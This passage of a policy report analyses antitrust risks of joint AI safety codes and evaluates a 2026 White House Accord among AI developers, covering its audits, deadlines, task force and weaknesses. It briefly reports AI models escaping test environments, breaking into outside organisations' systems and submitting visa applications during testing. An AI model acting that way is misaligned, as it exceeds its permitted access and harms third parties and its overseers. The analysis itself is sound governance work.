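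One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that suppressed competition. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety. A third thought developers had already shown that they lacked the incentives to prevent the dangers, and preferred regulation in advance. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

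Such a letter would be useful for joint testing or a new standards body, especially if it came quickly. It would be less reassuring to companies planning a pause, because a court could disagree with it and a later administration could change its mind. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes already allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

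The Justice Department and the FTC are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them to create safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity, which would describe cooperation the agencies would not normally challenge. The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about standards and safety testing, which it believes are often good for competition. Clearer rules would help even if they allowed nothing new, because fear of an investigation can deter cautious companies from lawful cooperation, as Lawfare explains.

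That fear has some basis. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and dropped it a few months later. An AI code that displeased the government could prompt a similar investigation.

### Which parts of a code are safest

Courts generally accept that an independent safety standard can help buyers, but they also look at the process that produced it. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep rival plastic conduit out of a building code. The Court held that they could be liable. An AI standards body should therefore include people who don't work for the leading developers, and shouldn't let those developers outvote everyone else.

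Private punishment can break antitrust law. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It audited its members, fined those that broke the rules and ran its own tribunals. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott, even though the designers argued that they were fighting unfair copying. Such enforcement measures can't make a boycott legal, and they may make the agreement easier to prove.

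Expelling a member carries less antitrust risk if the member can still compete. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a stationery shop as automatically illegal, because there was no proof that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. Expulsion would be riskier under an AI code whose members controlled most of the world's advanced computing power.

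| Feature of the code | Likely antitrust risk | Why | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low | Each company still sets its own prices and release dates | Publish the methods so that outsiders can use them |
| Independent safety standards | Low | Buyers learn more about the products | Give outsiders a real say and let members exceed the standard |
| Warnings about accidents and security threats | Low | Companies can prevent harm without limiting sales | Send them through a neutral body and leave out business plans |
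| A ban on releasing models that fail a safety test | Uncertain | It may delay products, but it addresses a specific danger | Use an outside tester and avoid fixed waiting periods |
| Deposits and expulsion | Uncertain | Much depends on the promise they enforce and the members' market power | Let an independent panel decide, and don't deny anyone essential supplies |
| A promise to pause if rivals do | Uncertain | Rivals may treat it as an offer | Take legal advice first and keep each company's decision separate |
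| A joint pause or limit on capability | High | It directly restricts what competitors produce | Ask the government to require it by law |
| A joint boycott of an outsider or offender | High | It uses the members' combined power to exclude a competitor | Let each supplier decide alone under its own contract |
| Sharing prices or release plans | High | It makes ordinary collusion easier | Let the auditor see the plans, but not the other members |

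These are estimates for American law, not predictions of how a judge would rule. European law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but allows some that produce benefits, give consumers a fair share of those benefits and restrict competition no more than necessary. Companies would have to prove the benefits. A code with members in several countries must satisfy the strictest law that applies.

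Companies should promise to complete specified tests, however long they take, rather than to test every model for three months, as in the earlier example. This avoids a fixed waiting period and lets a company that finds a faster method release sooner.

A joint pause or a limit on capability is harder to redesign to comply with antitrust rules, because its purpose is to restrict competitors. The companies would do better to ask for a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a rule that would restrict competition. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that the government had known about and tolerated their scheme to raise prices. If a statute orders a pause, each developer can stop because the law requires it, and a regulator can punish any that continues.

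## Worked example: judging the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. No statute backs it. The accord doesn't limit how capable models may become or when companies may release them, so it avoids most of the antitrust risk.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had the idea for the Accord after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner. Stan reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met at the White House, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. As with Responsible Care, the companies wrote most of their own rules, although administration officials helped shape the text.

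### What the companies promised

The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not break into computer systems or enter them in unintended ways.
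2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. It has to make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The clause about breaking into systems responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had escaped their tests.

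The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless. The Accord names no penalty for breaking them. Mascellino notes that Trump, who also signed, told reporters the Accord was "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

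The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met government officials and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company also "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

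As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor in December, keep to the timetable and still have no completed audit a year later.

### What the federal task force can do

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is a vice chair, along with Scott Kupor and the defence undersecretary Emil Michael.

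The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of models.

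Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force began by telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the instruction to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

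It is less clear what they could do to a company that ignored them. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Trump had signed an executive order on AI in June, but the review of frontier models it created is voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

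The task force's leaders do have some power through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Michael's department is a customer that developers would not want to lose. But the administration hasn't committed to using either power to enforce the Accord. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

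### A verdict on each task

| Task | Main evidence | Verdict | Smallest change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Hiring an auditor is cheap, but fixing a fault just before a launch may be expensive | Good for the December promises, poor for costly repairs | Have auditors tell the task force within a week about any serious fault that the company has not fixed |
| Membership | Six large companies signed, but Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers did not | Adequate for these promises, too narrow for a limit on capability | Invite Microsoft and Amazon to sign the same text and accept the same kind of deadlines |
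| Wording | The deadlines are clear, but each company can decide what its controls must achieve | Weak | Name one test result that would stop a release |
| Monitoring | Every company must hire an outsider, but it chooses the outsider and has no deadline for the results | Better than earlier American codes, but easy to evade | Publish a summary of the first audit by 30 June 2027 |
| Cost of breach | The text names no penalty | Very weak | Have the task force publish a list of which companies met each deadline |
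| Legal backing | The Accord creates no new legal duties | Weak | Have each company copy its promises into the safety framework that California requires |

The companies have little reason to miss the December deadlines. Even a deep audit would cost each of them only a few million dollars a year. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Refusing to hire an auditor would save a company very little and would be embarrassing.

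The expensive promise is to fix what the auditor finds. Suppose an auditor discovers a fault that will take six weeks to repair, and the company expects to lose $50 million for every week it delays the launch. Repairing the fault first would cost $300 million. If there is a 60% chance that outsiders will learn about a breach, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter the company from launching anyway, and the Accord itself imposes none.

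Lawsuits may partly fill the gap. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale, according to Duball. Such lawsuits should make companies more careful about models that escape and damage someone's computers, but victims of a weapon made with a model's help might struggle to prove that the developer was responsible. The Accord will therefore probably work better against escapes than against misuse, much as Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents than against pollution.

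The absence of Microsoft and Amazon does little harm at present, since no signatory will lose many customers to Microsoft by hiring an auditor. The Accord also attracted some companies with a lot of room for improvement, including xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings, and Meta, which had refused to sign the European code.

The membership would be a bigger problem if the signatories later agreed to slow down, because they would probably need some arrangement with China. Trump has turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

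The wording has improved since September. The original Accord set no deadlines, whereas anyone with access to a company's records can now tell whether it hired an auditor by 31 December. But the new timetable mostly lets an auditor check whether the right people and documents exist. A company that must adopt "minimum internal standards" can choose standards it already meets.

The hacking clause has also changed slightly. The September text forbids models from entering systems in "unintended" ways, while the White House's December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. If a company knows from its tests that a model sometimes breaks out, it can expect another escape without intending one, so the December wording might not cover it. The White House probably didn't mean to weaken the promise, but the January standards should use the original word.

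An internal team is useful only if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of OpenAI's staff had apparently seen the danger, but they could not make the company act. If a company had a rule that a particular test result stops a release, such a team could cite it, and the board committee could ask managers why they had overruled the team.

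The external auditor is the Accord's most promising part, but companies have a lot of freedom in choosing one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the text does not define who may serve as auditor, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to minor risks and present a favourable report as if it covered everything.

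Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, so she would benefit from strict rules about auditors' qualifications. Her objection is still a good one, because the forest certifiers and the auditors in Gujarat were lenient in these same circumstances. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts, explain their methods and let outsiders check their work.

A deadline for a public summary would be easier to agree on than all of Desai's rules. If the summary listed the auditor and who paid for the work, outsiders could discount a weak audit even if the signatories never agreed on what makes an audit good.

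A company that misses a deadline currently faces a penalty only if someone notices and complains publicly. The White House published the timetable, so it could easily publish a list of the companies that met it. But it has presented the Accord as a success and may not want to announce a failure. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. If the task force won't publish a list, a watchdog group could compile one from what the companies disclose.

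As for legal backing, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". Signatories covered by California's SB 53 could make the Accord's promises enforceable without waiting for Congress by adding them to their published safety frameworks. The state could then investigate and fine a company that broke them, at least until Congress overrode the state law. A company that did this would also show that it expected to keep the promises.

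### A first step or a substitute for law

Supporters mostly present the Accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants much stronger measures, signed it but stressed that it was only a start. Google's Sundar Pichai was more enthusiastic, calling the moment "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

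Starting with promises that everyone can accept has some merit. These companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a stricter text might have had only two or three signatures. They also agreed on dates within ten weeks of signing. This matters because the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, which had a deadline, is probably the best example of a joint code that changed what AI developers did. If the audits work, Congress could later require them and would already know roughly what they cost and what auditors need to see.

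Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejects the whole approach. He argues that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. An audit does little to change that race. A company may learn from an audit that its model is unsafe, but it still has the same reason to release the model before its rivals release theirs.

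The Accord could also delay a better law if it reassured the public without changing much. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the job as done.

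Both sides could be right about the audits and still disagree about the Accord, because they expect different things to happen next. The clause about future laws doesn't settle this, since it commits nobody to seeking one, and Johnson told reporters that agreement in Congress had been "elusive". The signatories' claim that the Accord is a start would be more believable if they set a date to jointly ask Congress to require external audits. A company that considers the Accord sufficient would presumably refuse, which would at least reveal the disagreement.

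### Five signs to watch in 2027

| Date | A sign that the Accord is holding | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | All six companies have named their auditors | A company has no auditor, refuses to name it, or has hired a firm that designed the controls |
| 31 January | Each company has published its minimum standards, and at least one test result would stop a release | A company keeps its standards secret, or no result would stop a release |
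| 12 February | The task force has said which companies met their deadlines | It ignores a missed deadline or declares that everyone complied without giving evidence |
| 30 June | Every company has published a summary of an audit, including any serious faults and when it fixed them | A company has published nothing, or all six auditors report that they found no serious faults |
| 31 December | A company has delayed, restricted or withdrawn a model because of an auditor's finding | A company has released a model despite a serious fault its auditor reported, and nobody has penalized it |

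Some of these tests go beyond what the companies promised. The timetable does not require them to name their auditors or publish their standards, so a company that keeps this information private has not broken its word. But outsiders need some evidence to tell whether the Accord is holding, and a company that is keeping its promises benefits from providing it.

The June and December dates are not official either. A basic audit typically takes a few weeks, so June leaves enough time for one. By then, six perfect reports would be more worrying than a few bad ones, because models from three of the signatories had escaped their test environments by September 2026 and careful auditors should find something.

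The early signs can do more to damage confidence in the Accord than to raise it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the Accord will change what companies do when safety is expensive. If it will, there might be a 95% chance that all six name their auditors on time. If it won't, they may still do so, because naming an auditor is easy, so the chance might be 80%. By Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in light of new evidence, success would raise the observer's estimate only from 30% to 34%:

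(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.34

If even one company failed, the estimate would fall to about 10%.

A delayed release would be much more informative. If there is a 50% chance of seeing one when the Accord matters and a 10% chance when it doesn't, seeing one would raise the estimate from 30% to 68%. Seeing none would lower it to 19%. All these probabilities are guesses, and another observer could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down before January would make it harder to decide afterwards that whatever happened was a good sign.

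The observer should also record each company's practices before the deadlines. Anthropic had already given METR's evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI was expanding its work with outsiders, so if either company names an auditor, that will be little evidence of the Accord's effect. A thorough first audit at xAI or Meta would probably be a bigger change. OpenAI shelved a model before it signed, so another delay there would be weaker evidence than a delay at a company that had never held a model back.

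Microsoft and Amazon provide a rough comparison. If they hire similar auditors at the same time, customers or the threat of a law may be driving the change rather than the Accord. But they might also be copying the signatories, in which case the Accord would deserve some credit. Statements about why they acted, especially internal ones that later become public, would help separate these explanations.

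The last sign may never get a fair test, because auditors may not find a serious fault just before an important launch. In that case, an observer would learn little from a year without delays about what a company would do under pressure. The observer should look for smaller sacrifices, such as taking computing power away from a new model to repair test environments, or letting an auditor publish an embarrassing finding.
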